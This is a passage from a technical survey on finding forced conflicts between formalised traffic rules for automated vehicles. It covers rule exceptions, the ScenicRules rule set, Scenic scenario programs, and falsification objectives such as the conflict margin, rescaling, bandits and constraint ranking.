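A second rule forbids abrupt braking without reason. When the ego vehicle is behind another vehicle, it may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle does, unless it has already lost the safe distance. Suppose the drafter leaves out this exception. The ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s when a car doing 20 m/s starts to cut in 15 metres ahead, and the neighbouring lanes are full. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², it hits the other car after 1.8 seconds. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it recovers the safe distance in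 0.9 seconds but breaks the shortened braking rule. The scenario meets both conditions for a forced conflict, but the conflict comes from a drafting error, so the remedy is to restore the exception rather than decide which rule has priority.

The published rule set seems to contain a gap of this kind. On a stretch without a speed limit, its traffic-flow rule requires the ego vehicle to drive faster than 78 km/h unless there is a slow vehicle ahead in its own lane. Another rule forbids driving faster than the traffic in the lane to the left, except that the ego vehicle may pass a queue at up to 20 km/h above the queue's speed. If the left lane is queueing at 40 km/h and the ego vehicle's own lane is free, it must pass the queue at less than 60 km/h and at more than 78 km/h. It can satisfy both rules only by merging left behind the queue. Extending the traffic-flow rule's exception to queues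 in the next lane would remove the conflict.

The stopped-car example from the previous section depends on an exception too. Suppose that the lane boundary is a solid white line on a British road. *Lines and lane markings on the road*, a bulletin that reprints parts of Britain's Highway Code, gives the relevant rule, number 129. Drivers must not cross the line, except to enter a side road or premises when it is safe. If necessary, and if the road is clear, they may also cross it to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. As a formula:

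always (if the car is over the line then (it is turning off safely, or the road is clear and it needs to pass a vehicle on the list))

If the drafter writes only "stay in the lane", a search will report a conflict for every gap between 42 and 53 metres. If the rule includes its exceptions, the conflict remains only when the road is not clear. The drafter still has to define "clear", for instance as no oncoming vehicle within a set number of seconds.

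Exceptions are easy to miss because they may appear in a different rule. Rule 165, in *using the road 159 to 203*, bans overtaking that would cross double white lines when the solid line is nearest the driver, but it mentions the exceptions only by adding "but see Rule 129". Translating Rule 165 alone therefore produces a ban without exceptions.

A drafter also has to decide whether an exception permits something or requires it. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, start from the rule that a car at a red light must stop before the stop line. They then use "or" to add the alternative that a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind the car and the car crosses the line. They say a car that stays put and blocks the ambulance violates the specification, but that car satisfies the formula as printed, because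 it meets the first half of the "or" by stopping before the line. The formula permits the car to cross but does not require it to, so the duty to make way needs a separate formula. Once added, that duty conflicts with the original red-light rule whenever an ambulance is stuck behind the car, but it does not conflict with the amended rule.

The thresholds inside an exception also matter. Manas and Paschke count one object as "in front of" another if they are in the same lane and at most 1 metre apart, and they define "behind" similarly. If the exception used the same threshold, an ambulance 3 metres back would not activate it, and the false conflict would return.

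In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider it an open question how to ensure that digital rules match the original intent. They propose formal checks for this, but someone still has to state the intent.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. Their planner instead uses priorities to resolve conflicts during the drive. For a scenario search, it is reasonable to write every exception stated in the law into the rules and use the search to find the cases that the law does not mention.

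### The ScenicRules rule set

Few teams will want to draft every rule themselves, and they can reuse the 19 formalised rules that Chang and colleagues provide in ScenicRules. These cover collisions, road boundaries, clearance, speed, progress and comfort. Each rule has a violation score that is positive when the car breaks the rule. For example, the speed-limit score is the square of the largest excess over the limit, and the collision scores depend on kinetic energy.

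Fourteen of the rules are STL formulas. The other five, for lane keeping, lane centring and comfort, are quantities to minimise, such as the number of time steps the car spends partly outside its lane. Every drive has some jerk, so "minimise jerk" doesn't define when a car has kept the rule. A conflict search needs that definition, and the drafter can supply it by setting a threshold, as Chang and colleagues suggest for lane centring. The formulas also need checking before use, because the printed score for time to collision with other vehicles measures deceleration and appears to be a copy of the score for the rule above it.

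Chang and colleagues tested the rules against human judgements in Reasonable Crowd, an existing dataset of 92 scenarios. Each scenario has several possible drives, and the dataset records which drive people preferred in each pair. With the rules in a fixed priority order, the rulebook's ranking matched the aggregate human preference in 80.9% of pairs. This is almost as good as a typical person, since the median annotator agreed with the aggregate about 84% of the time. A random forest trained on the dataset reached 82.3%. The test evaluated the formulas and the priority order together, so it cannot show that any single threshold is right. It also left out the progress and comfort rules.

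In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the ego vehicle. The rulebook ranked drives that swerved to gain clearance higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause. The cut-in exception does this for the safe-distance rule, but the clearance rules have no equivalent.

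They also rewrote some of the rules and repeated the comparison:

| Version | Agreement with people | Pairs where the preferred drive changed | Pairs where the deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: add up all shortfalls instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: define front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
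| Correct side of the road: check only the car's centre instead of its whole outline | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

Agreement barely changed in the third row, but a different rule decided the outcome in 251 pairs. This matters more for a conflict search than for a benchmark, because the aim is to find a clash between two particular rules. If a car diagonally ahead counts as "front" in one version and "left" in another, the same drive breaks a different rule in each.

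### A scenario as a program

ScenicRules describes its scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes in which some values can stay open. The core of a program for the stopped-car example might look like this:

```
param EGO_SPEED = VerifaiRange(15, 30)
param GAP = VerifaiRange(20, 80)

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
start = new OrientedPoint in lane.centerline
obstacle = new OrientedPoint following roadDirection from start for (globalParameters.GAP + 4.5)

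ego = new Car at start,
    with speed globalParameters.EGO_SPEED,
    with behavior EgoBehavior()
stopped = new Car at obstacle
```

The two `VerifaiRange` lines define the search space, a speed in m/s and a gap in metres. VerifAI, a testing toolkit that works with Scenic, picks a value from each range for every run. Scenic measures positions from the centre of a car, so the program adds one car length, here 4.5 metres, to the gap between bumpers. Scenic draws the lane (in the `Uniform` line) and the starting point at random, and the search has no control over them. One run could therefore take place on a straight road and another, with the same speed and gap, on a bend. For a repeatable result, the engineer has to fix the lane and the starting point or make them parameters too.

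One of the benchmark's own programs has a four-way intersection, the ego vehicle, two other cars and a pedestrian who crosses the road:

| Setting | Value | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Target speed of each of the three cars | 6–11 m/s | Search |
| Strength of the ego vehicle's braking | 0.5–1.0 of full braking | Search |
| Distance at which the ego vehicle starts to brake | 6–10 m | Search |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1–3 m/s | Search |
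| Pedestrian's distance ahead of the ego vehicle at the start | 5–15 m | Search |
| Pedestrian's distance to the side at the start | 8 m | Fixed |
| Map and car model | One of each | Fixed |
| Intersection, lanes and the cars' starting points | Any that fit the description | Random draw |

Three of the seven searched parameters, the ego vehicle's target speed, braking strength and braking distance, are settings of its built-in controller. They are useful for falsification, but a conflict search should not treat them as scenario parameters, because the set of possible trajectories already includes every way of braking. The scenario parameters should still include the ego vehicle's starting speed.

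The other road users follow scripts. One car turns right, the other follows its lane, and the pedestrian walks across at a constant speed. None of them react to the ego vehicle, which can create false conflicts. If a scripted car is following close behind, braking for the pedestrian leads to a rear-end collision that any attentive driver would have avoided. The search would then report a conflict between protecting the pedestrian and keeping clear of other vehicles. Scenic's `interrupt when` statement can make a scripted driver brake when something comes too close, but the benchmark's program uses it only for the ego vehicle.

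Settings outside the program can also create conflicts. An example configuration in *Falsification of Driving Systems*, part of the ScenicRules benchmark's documentation, ends each run after 180 steps, which is 18 seconds at ten steps a second. A car that keeps to 30 km/h covers 150 metres in that time, so the progress rule and the speed limit conflict if the goal is 190 metres away, though a longer run would remove the conflict.

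### Choosing the ranges

If the ranges are too narrow, the search will miss conflicts. With the braking and steering limits of the stopped-car example, the two rules conflict only above about 19.5 m/s, so a search over the benchmark's range of 6–11 m/s would not find the conflict.

Ranges that are too wide produce conflicts that no driver would meet, so it helps to ask how the ego vehicle could have reached the situations each range allows. At 25 m/s and 48 metres from a stopped car, the ego vehicle is in a forced conflict, but on an open road it would have seen the car much earlier and slowed down. Maierhofer and colleagues' speed rule requires a car to be able to stop within its field of view. The scenario becomes plausible if a lorry was driving between the two cars and changed lanes at the last moment. The lorry then belongs in the program, because its position limits what the ego vehicle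 could have seen and where it can swerve.

The search should allow scenarios in which other drivers break traffic rules. More than a third of the vehicles in the German recordings failed to keep the safe distance, so requiring all other drivers to obey the law would exclude much of ordinary traffic.

Independent ranges also create implausible combinations. A gap of 20 metres is normal at 8 m/s but dangerous at 30 m/s, and separate ranges for speed and gap allow both. Scenic can reject unwanted scenes with a `require` statement, but Chang and colleagues note that such statements cannot refer to the searched parameters. A simple alternative is to search over speed and time gap, and have the program multiply them to get the distance. In the stopped-car example, this also makes the lower limit of the conflict constant, because the sidestep takes 1.67 seconds at any speed. At 25 m/s, the conflict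 covers time gaps from 1.67 to 2.12 seconds.

### Where the scenarios come from

Ranges vary only the numbers within one layout, so someone also has to decide which road users are present and what they are doing. Chang and colleagues wrote a generator that produces a Scenic program from a short list of road users, manoeuvres and relative positions. With up to three other road users, there are more than a million combinations.

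To choose a manageable set, they encoded each layout as a list of attributes and measured the distance between two layouts by the number of entries that differ. They then used greedy k-center selection, which repeatedly adds the layout farthest from those already chosen. This gave 200 common scenarios: 100 of the 1,616 layouts with two other cars, and 100 of the 3,232 with two other cars and a pedestrian. In the second group, every unselected layout differs from a selected one in at most two of its seven entries. The selection covers manoeuvres well, but a conflict may depend on a two-entry difference, such as whether a car is ahead and going straight or behind and changing lanes.

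Another 27 scenarios come from collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes for automated vehicles. Chang and colleagues reduced each report to a paragraph and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the Scenic program. This took about 30 seconds, and the program usually needed small corrections by hand. These scenarios are plausible because they are based on real collisions, at least until someone widens their ranges.

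None of these methods uses the rules. An "if A then B" rule holds trivially when A never happens, so a layout chosen for variety may not test the rule. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) instead generates scenarios from the "if" part of the formula. The tool first finds the distinct arrangements of road users, up to a maximum number of vehicles, that would make this part true. For example, it splits "A or B" into three cases: only A, only B, and both. Each arrangement becomes a graph of relations such as "behind" or "near", with labels for when each relation must hold.

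STADA then writes a Scenic program for the opening scene, in which "near" becomes a distance of 10 to 16 metres. It plans a varied set of routes that lead towards the later relations and simulates them in CARLA. During the simulation, it slows vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up those behind so that they meet the ego vehicle.

Saha and colleagues tested STADA on the "if" parts of eight rules from Virginia's traffic law, plus a relaxed version of one of them. With about 80 simulations, it produced 12 of the 15 physically possible arrangements. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, produced 5. One of the arrangements STADA missed required two cars to reach an intersection in the same simulation frame. With this requirement relaxed, the cars arrived within 0.15 seconds of each other with one driving system and 0.4 seconds with the other. Another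 required the ego vehicle to overtake in the opposing lane, which neither driving system would do.

That second obstacle matters less in a conflict search, which does not depend on what one planner will do. As in the solver check for boundary conditions, engineers could join the "if" parts of two rules with "and" and give the result to STADA, though Saha and colleagues tested only single rules. Their graphs also contain relations but not exact speeds and gaps, so an optimiser would still have to search for those values within each arrangement.

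## Choosing what the search should minimise

An optimiser needs one number for each scenario, but two rules give two robustness values. Joining the rules with "and" produces the single formula that falsification tools usually take. Minimising the robustness of that formula finds plenty of violations, but many of them are not forced conflicts.

The table below compares four objectives on the stopped-car example, at a speed of 25 m/s and gaps from 20 to 80 metres. Three of the objectives score a particular planner's run, so the example assumes that the ego vehicle has an over-cautious planner. At gaps of at least 65 metres, it brakes and stops in its lane. At shorter gaps, it swerves as far as the barrier allows, although it could still stop from 53 metres. ρ_A and ρ_B are the robustness values of this planner's run for the clearance rule and the lane rule, and m(θ) is the conflict margin.

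| Minimise | A negative value means | Gaps with a negative value | Gaps with the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(ρ_A, ρ_B) | The planner broke at least one rule | Below 65 m | 24 to 65 m |
| max(ρ_A, ρ_B) | The planner broke both rules | Below 42 m | About 24 m |
| ρ_B, with ρ_A ≥ 0 | The planner kept rule A and broke rule B | 42 to 65 m | 42 to 65 m |
| m(θ), with each rule achievable alone | Every manoeuvre breaks a rule | 42 to 53 m | 42 to 52 m |

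Only the last objective picks out the forced conflicts. It is also the only one that needs a search over ego trajectories for every scenario.

### The objectives on the stopped car

These are the scores at five gaps, with distances in metres:

| Gap | What the planner does | ρ_A | ρ_B | Smaller | Larger | Conflict margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Brakes and stops 17.9 m short | 16.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 16.92 | 0.85 |
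| 60 | Swerves and passes 1 m away | 0 | −1.95 | −1.95 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 48 | Swerves and passes 1 m away | 0 | −1.95 | −1.95 | 0 | −0.975 |
| 35 | Swerves and passes 0.85 m away | −0.15 | −1.95 | −1.95 | −0.15 | −0.975 |
| 25 | Swerves and passes 9 cm away | −0.91 | −1.95 | −1.95 | −0.91 | −1 |

The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, so minimising it finds whichever single violation is easiest. This robustness is the same at every gap from 24 to 65 metres, because the planner leaves its lane by the same amount each time. It therefore cannot guide the optimiser's choice between these gaps, and a falsification tool normally stops at the first negative value. If the search samples the gaps evenly, only a quarter of the violations are forced conflicts. About half come from gaps where rule A is impossible to satisfy, and the remaining quarter are swerves the car did not need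 to make.

Minimising the robustness of rule A alone is worse, because the search misses the forced conflicts. ρ_A drops to zero when the planner starts to swerve at 65 metres and stays there down to 42 metres, since the swerve leaves exactly the required clearance. The planner therefore counts as compliant in this search between 42 and 53 metres. ρ_A becomes negative only when the gap is too short for the whole sidestep. It is lowest at gaps below about 24 metres, where the car hits the obstacle and no manoeuvre could have kept rule A.

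The larger of the two scores is the robustness of "A or B", so it is negative only when the planner breaks both rules. In a forced conflict, a competent planner breaks one rule and keeps the other, so this objective never goes below zero in the band. Its lowest value here is at about 24 metres, where the car passes close to the obstacle while outside its lane. Minimising this score is a reasonable way to find planners that handle a conflict badly, but a poor way to find the conflict itself.

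Minimising ρ_B while requiring ρ_A ≥ 0 finds planner trade-offs, in which the planner keeps rule A but breaks rule B. The constraint removes every gap below 42 metres, where rule A fails. About half of the remaining gaps are forced conflicts, and in the other half the planner swerved although it could have stopped. The search also has to be run with the two rules swapped, because another planner might stay in its lane and break the clearance rule instead. The swapped search finds nothing for this planner.

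A tool that accepts only a formula can run the same search by trying to falsify "if A then B", which a run violates exactly when it keeps A and breaks B. The formula's robustness is the larger of −ρ_A and ρ_B. In this example, that value falls to zero but no lower, because the swerving car has no spare clearance. The tool would report a violation only if the barrier were slightly further away.

### Minimising the conflict margin

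Written out, the fourth objective is

minimise m(θ) over all permitted θ,

subject to: max over τ in T(θ) of ρ_A(τ) ≥ 0, and max over τ in T(θ) of ρ_B(τ) ≥ 0.

The two constraints require that each rule be achievable alone. Without them, this search also overshoots, because the lowest margin is −1, which occurs at gaps below about 30 metres, where rule A is impossible. The constraints also guide an optimiser that has overshot back towards larger gaps, since the best achievable ρ_A rises from −0.91 at 25 metres to −0.15 at 35 metres and reaches zero at 42 metres.

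The drawback is the extra computation, since each scenario now requires three searches over ego trajectories, one for the margin and one for each constraint. If each search tries 200 trajectories, covering 1,000 scenarios takes 600,000 trials.

If the planner's own run kept both rules with some margin, there is no conflict and the inner searches can be skipped. With the over-cautious planner, this check eliminates gaps above 65 metres, a quarter of the range. A planner that stopped whenever it could would eliminate all gaps above 53 metres. It is therefore useful to filter with a good planner, even if the engineers want to test a different one.

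Errors in the inner search are more serious. If the inner search misses the best trajectory, the computed margin is too low, and an outer search that minimises the margin will favour scenarios where this happens. Some of the reported conflicts may therefore be failures of the inner search, so each reported conflict needs a separate proof.

No published method seems to search driving scenarios for the lowest conflict margin between two traffic rules, though one may exist in a neighbouring field under another name. Several methods do part of this. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers the inner search for three fixed scenarios. In one, the ego vehicle approaches a parked vehicle, and the optimal-control problem has no solution while every rule is in force. Relaxing one rule produces a trajectory that stops behind the parked vehicle. Relaxing lane keeping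 and comfort as well produces one that breaks the lane rule slightly, with a violation score of 0.058 (positive scores mean violations here). The method can therefore detect that a given scenario has no fully compliant trajectory, but it does not search for such scenarios.

*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) works through another fixed case. The ego vehicle has a green light for a left turn and waits in the middle of the intersection for oncoming cars. The light turns red while it waits, and from then on no control input complies with the traffic-light rules. The repair keeps those rules and raises the limits on speed and acceleration so that the car can turn before the oncoming cars arrive. If the old limits described what the car could physically do, the conflict was unavoidable and the repair requires a more capable car. If they were set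 for comfort, the car could have complied with the traffic-light rules by exceeding those limits.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) places STL requirements on both the ego vehicle and an attacking car. The ego vehicle's requirements include keeping a minimum clearance and staying within 0.8 metres of the lane centre, much like rules A and B.

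One of the attacker's requirements would also be useful in a conflict search. It excludes immediate collisions by keeping the two cars at least 5 centimetres apart for the first 1.8 seconds, and it could stand in for the check that rule A is achievable while taking less computation. In the stopped-car example, a car that held its speed of 25 m/s would cover 45 metres in that time, so such a requirement would remove all the impossible gaps, but also just over a quarter of the forced conflicts.

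### The scale problem

Both scores in the stopped-car example are in metres, but few pairs of rules share a unit. Changing units does not affect the sign of the conflict margin, but it can change which rule has the smaller score, and therefore the direction in which the optimiser moves.

The transmission example from Sato and colleagues shows how severe this problem can be. The task is to find throttle and brake inputs that get a car into third gear within 30 seconds without exceeding an engine speed of 2,400 rpm or a road speed of 60. Early in the search, the engine-speed score masks the scores for gear and road speed.

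Later in the search, the gear score causes the trouble. Sato and colleagues compare three inputs:

| Input | Engine score | Road-speed score | Gear score | Smallest score | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brake, no throttle | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| Moderate throttle, no brake | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| A third input | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

The second input is almost a solution, since it exceeds the engine limit by only 9 rpm. But the smallest score puts the first input ahead of it, although that car hardly moves. Being two gears short counts as −2, which looks like a tiny violation next to −9. (The last column belongs to a remedy described below.)

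For traffic rules, a clearance in metres and a speed in km/h differ less than this, but a score based on kinetic energy can easily be in the thousands. The problem also occurs inside a single rule. The pedestrian rule from the background section takes the larger of a distance score and a speed score at every moment, so one can hide the other.

Rules that use the same quantity avoid the problem. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of a yearly competition for falsification tools. One benchmark requires each of the four gaps between five cars in a row to stay above 7.5. All four scores are distances of a similar size, so taking the smallest is harmless.

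### Why rescaling is not enough

The simplest remedy is to divide each score by a typical value. Peltomäki and Porres did this in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) for a rule that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. They divided the engine speed by 3,000 and the speed margin by 35, so that both became fractions. They warn that the scale problem can persist even after appropriate scaling.

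An experiment by Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, explains why. The rule was that road speed must stay below a threshold and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the road speed and its threshold by various factors and ran Breach 30 times on each of five versions of the rule. The middle column gives the average number of runs that found a violation, and the last column gives the result for their own method:

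| Factor applied to road speed | Breach | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying the road speed by 10 brings it to about the same scale as the engine speed, as an engineer would do to make the comparison fair. Breach then almost never succeeded, because it kept searching for ways to push the engine above 4,780 rpm, which the model cannot do, even though the speed limit could be broken. Dividing the road speed by 100 solved the problem almost completely, because the road-speed score was then nearly always the smaller one and Breach focused on breaking the speed limit.

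The best scale depends on which rule the search can break. The engineer doesn't know this in advance, so equal scales are only a reasonable first guess.

### Working on one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues' method avoids the comparison by treating the two halves of the rule as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler has to divide coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that may turn out to be better. Each half of the rule is a machine, and playing it means running one round of optimisation on that half.

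The reward for a half of the rule is the fraction of its starting robustness that the search has removed so far:

reward = (highest robustness so far − latest robustness) / highest robustness so far.

Suppose the clearance score has fallen from 10 metres to 4, and an engine-speed score from 2,000 rpm to 1,800. The rewards are the fractional falls, 0.6 and 0.1, so the units cancel. The next round goes to the half with the higher total of reward and bonus. The bonus is larger for a half that has had few rounds, so an unpromising rule is still tried occasionally. The last column of the table shows that the success rate barely depends on the scale. The method also outperformed Breach on the original benchmarks, where the units had not been changed.

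An "or" is false only when both sides are false at the same moment, so when the method works on one side, it measures that side's robustness only at the moments when the other side is already false. This matters for traffic rules because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Zhang and colleagues note that most industrial specifications have this if-then form.

Peltomäki and Porres tested a similar idea with more than two rules. Their method trains neural networks to predict the robustness of a test and to propose new tests with low robustness. They used an artificial problem with three functions, only one of which can fall below zero, and allowed 80 evaluations per run. With networks trained on only the smallest of the three values, 16 of 50 runs found a violation. Training separate networks for every function at each step raised this to 39 but took more computation. Choosing one function at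 a time, with a higher probability for those that had produced the lowest values before, raised it to 46 and needed less training than updating the networks for all three.

These methods suit the first objective in the opening table, where breaking any one rule is enough. They do not help find a trade-off, which requires one rule to hold while the other fails. Sato and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues' bandit also cannot handle the search for a trajectory that satisfies several rules together. This is the inner search for the conflict margin.

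### Scoring one part and checking the rest

QB-robustness (quantitative-Boolean robustness), the measure used by the falsification tool ForeSee, extends the same idea to nested formulas. The tool picks one predicate, computes ordinary robustness only along the path to it through the formula, and checks everything else as true or false. For "A and B" with A on the path, the score is A's robustness if B is true and minus infinity if B is false. For "A or B", it is plus infinity if B is true and A's robustness if B is false. The sign still shows whether the run satisfies the formula, but the calculation never compares a speed with a distance.

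When the speed predicate is on the path for the pedestrian rule, moments with no pedestrian within 25 metres score plus infinity, so they do not affect the minimum. In the six-second drive from the background section, only the fourth second remains, with a score of +4 km/h. An optimiser that lowers this score makes the car slow down later or less, which is the failure the rule is meant to prevent.

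To find out which predicate to follow, ForeSee arranges the possible paths as a tree, runs a short optimisation at the end of each, and returns more often to the paths where robustness has fallen fastest. There is one path for each predicate, so the effort grows in proportion to the length of the formula. The method gains little when a violation requires every part of the formula to fail and each part is hard to break, because then no path is better than the others. ForeSee was one of the eight tools in the 2026 competition, according to Khandait and colleagues.

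The infinite scores are a disadvantage in a trade-off search. If the tool falsifies "if A then B" along the path to B, every scenario in which the planner breaks A scores plus infinity, whether it missed the required clearance by 1 centimetre or by 1 metre. In the stopped-car example, once the optimiser goes below 42 metres, the score gives it no direction for getting back.

### Treating one rule as a constraint and ranking the candidates

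Sato and colleagues make one rule the objective and turn the others into constraints. This keeps the conflict between the rules in the structure of the problem, which taking a minimum would lose. The optimiser then compares candidates by rank instead of by robustness.

The underlying optimiser is CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that is common in falsification. It draws a population of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, selects the best, and shifts and reshapes the distribution to fit them. Sato and colleagues changed only the selection step, using an existing technique called multiple constraint ranking. Each candidate gets these ranks, with 1 as the best:

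- its rank on the objective
- its rank on each constraint, according to how badly it violates that constraint (all candidates that satisfy it share rank 1)
- its rank by the number of constraints it violates

The method selects the candidate with the lowest sum of ranks. While no candidate in the population satisfies all the constraints, the sum leaves out the rank on the objective, so only the constraints count.

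In the transmission example, with engine speed as the objective, the moderate-throttle input ranks second on the objective and first on everything else, for a total of 5. The car with its brake fully on ranks first on the objective and on road speed, third on gear and second on the number of violations, for a total of 7. The moderate-throttle input, which is 9 rpm away from a solution, therefore ranks higher because its total is lower.

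The same calculation works for planner trade-offs. Four candidates from the stopped-car example have gaps of 70, 48, 35 and 25 metres, and the objective is to minimise ρ_B subject to ρ_A ≥ 0. Their totals are 6, 3, 7 and 8, so the forced conflict at 48 metres ranks first because it has the lowest total. Among the candidates that break the constraint, 35 metres ranks above 25, which moves the search back towards the band.

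Sato and colleagues tested the method on the task of satisfying several requirements at once, with 20 trials per task and a limit of 600 seconds. They compared it with Breach in its original form and with Breach using the same Python implementation of CMA-ES as their own method. Since any requirement can serve as the objective, they tried each one and reported the best and the worst choice. The numbers are successful trials out of 20:

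| Task | Breach | Breach, Python CMA-ES | Ranking, best objective | Ranking, worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third gear, speed up to 60, engine up to 2,500 rpm | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, engine up to 2,400 rpm | 4 | 7 | 19 | 6 |
| The same, engine up to 2,300 rpm | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Reach a speed of 100, then drop to 65 by the end | 12 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Reach a speed of 50 in 10 s, engine up to 2,700 rpm | 19 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
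| Fuel controller | 4 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Wind turbine | 10 | 16 | 20 | 19 |

In an eighth task, every method succeeded in all 20 trials. The ranking helps most where the requirements conflict most. When the engine limit tightens from 2,500 to 2,300 rpm, Breach drops from 14 successes to none, while the ranking still has 9. In most of its failed runs, Breach stopped before the time limit because the gear score dominated and did not improve.

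Part of the gain over the original Breach comes from the Python implementation rather than from ranking, since that implementation alone raised the wind-turbine result from 10 to 16. It is therefore the fairer baseline, and the best ranking clearly outperforms it on four of the seven tasks.

The choice of objective matters a great deal in the hardest task, where the search succeeded 9 times with engine speed as the objective and never with gear. But gear was the best choice when the limit was 2,500 rpm. Sato and colleagues recommend making the hardest requirement the objective, which assumes the engineer knows which one it is. With two traffic rules, it is easy to try each as the objective.

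The method suits two of the jobs in a conflict search. One is finding a trade-off, which is a run that satisfies "A" and "not B". The other is computing the conflict margin, which means looking for an ego trajectory that satisfies A and B together. Both are the same kind of task as those in the table, except that the second uses the ego vehicle's controls in place of throttle and brake inputs. But when Breach or the ranking method finds no solution, that does not prove that none exists. At 2,300 rpm, 11 of 20 trials failed with the best settings although a solution exists. A conflict search that took one failed trial as evidence of a forced conflict would have reported one more than half the time.

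### Aiming at the edge

Inside the forced-conflict band, the conflict margin is almost flat, so minimising it further does not lead to more useful scenarios. The edges of the band are more informative, because an engineer who knows that the conflict occurs between 42 and 53 metres can describe the whole set of scenarios with two numbers.

Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed an objective that leads to such an edge. They start from the observation that some collisions are unavoidable, for example when another car moves into the ego vehicle's lane at very short range, and that developers learn more from collisions that a small change would have prevented. Their cost function is

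cost = (1 + s)(v² + t²),

where v is the relative speed at the collision, t is the shortest time to collision during the run, and s is the share of the vehicle's side that the impact covers, from 0 to 1. In a collision, t is zero, so a slow graze costs less than a fast full-width crash. If the cars never touch, v and s come from the moment with the shortest time to collision, on the assumption that both cars carry on as they were. A near miss therefore costs less than a comfortable pass.

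For a planner that always brakes in its lane, this function has its minimum almost exactly at the edge of the stopped-car conflict. From 48 metres, the ego vehicle hits the obstacle at 7 m/s across its full width, which gives a value of 2 × 49 = 98. From 52 metres it hits at 1 m/s, and the value is 2. It stops in time from 53 metres, where the value is about 23, and from 60 metres, where it is about 195. The value falls to zero at the stopping distance, 52.1 metres. This is 1 metre inside the upper edge of the band because the function does not account for the required clearance. With this planner, a search that minimised the robustness of rule A could have ended at any distance below 52.1 metres.

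The cost also has a scale problem, because it adds a squared speed to a squared time. Two seconds to collision count as much as 2 m/s of impact speed, and in the example above the speed term makes up almost all of the cost.

Tuncali and Fainekos minimised this cost in two ways, with S-TaLiRo and with a rapidly-exploring random tree. The tree stores intermediate traffic states and grows by simulating a short new stretch from one of them. It mostly keeps stretches that lower the cost, but it also favours new situations. In an open scene with two other cars, S-TaLiRo reached a lower average cost than the tree, 12.5 against 17.7. The tree did better when three cars drove between the ego vehicle and the car whose path the search controlled. In 100 runs each, the tree brought that car into the ego vehicle's lane 28 times and caused 11 collisions, compared with 5 times and 2 collisions for S-TaLiRo.

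S-TaLiRo usually failed because it moved the car closer to the ego vehicle, which reduced the time to collision and therefore the cost, until the car hit one of the cars in between. Going around them would have raised the cost at first. But when S-TaLiRo did produce a low-speed collision, the collision's cost was far lower than that of any the tree found. Tuncali and Fainekos suggest using the tree to find a promising area and the optimiser to refine it. This also makes sense for finding conflicts in heavy traffic, where the other cars divide the set of scenarios into separate regions.

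The edge that this cost function finds depends on the planner. For the braking planner, it matches the physical limit, because that planner brakes as hard as the car can. For the over-cautious planner, the boundary between collision and near miss is at about 24 metres, well below the band. The search could find the upper edge of a forced conflict for any planner by minimising the absolute value of the conflict margin, which is zero at 53 metres. The lower edge requires a second search, for the gap at which the best achievable robustness of rule A falls to zero.

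Other researchers have looked for the boundaries of a particular system. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, and search it by gradient descent, which cannot be used on the simulator directly. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) looks for the states in which a neural-network driver starts to misbehave and adds them to its training data. The retrained drivers had up to three times the original success rate on new tracks. These results show that boundary cases can help improve a planner, but retraining cannot resolve a forced conflict.

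A search can also run backwards in time. *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, starts from unsafe states and looks for movements of the car ahead that lead to them. This drastically cut computation time and exposed flaws even in sophisticated cruise controls. For a rule conflict, the search would start from a state just inside the band and look for ordinary traffic that could have put the ego vehicle there. If it finds none, the conflict may not arise in practice.

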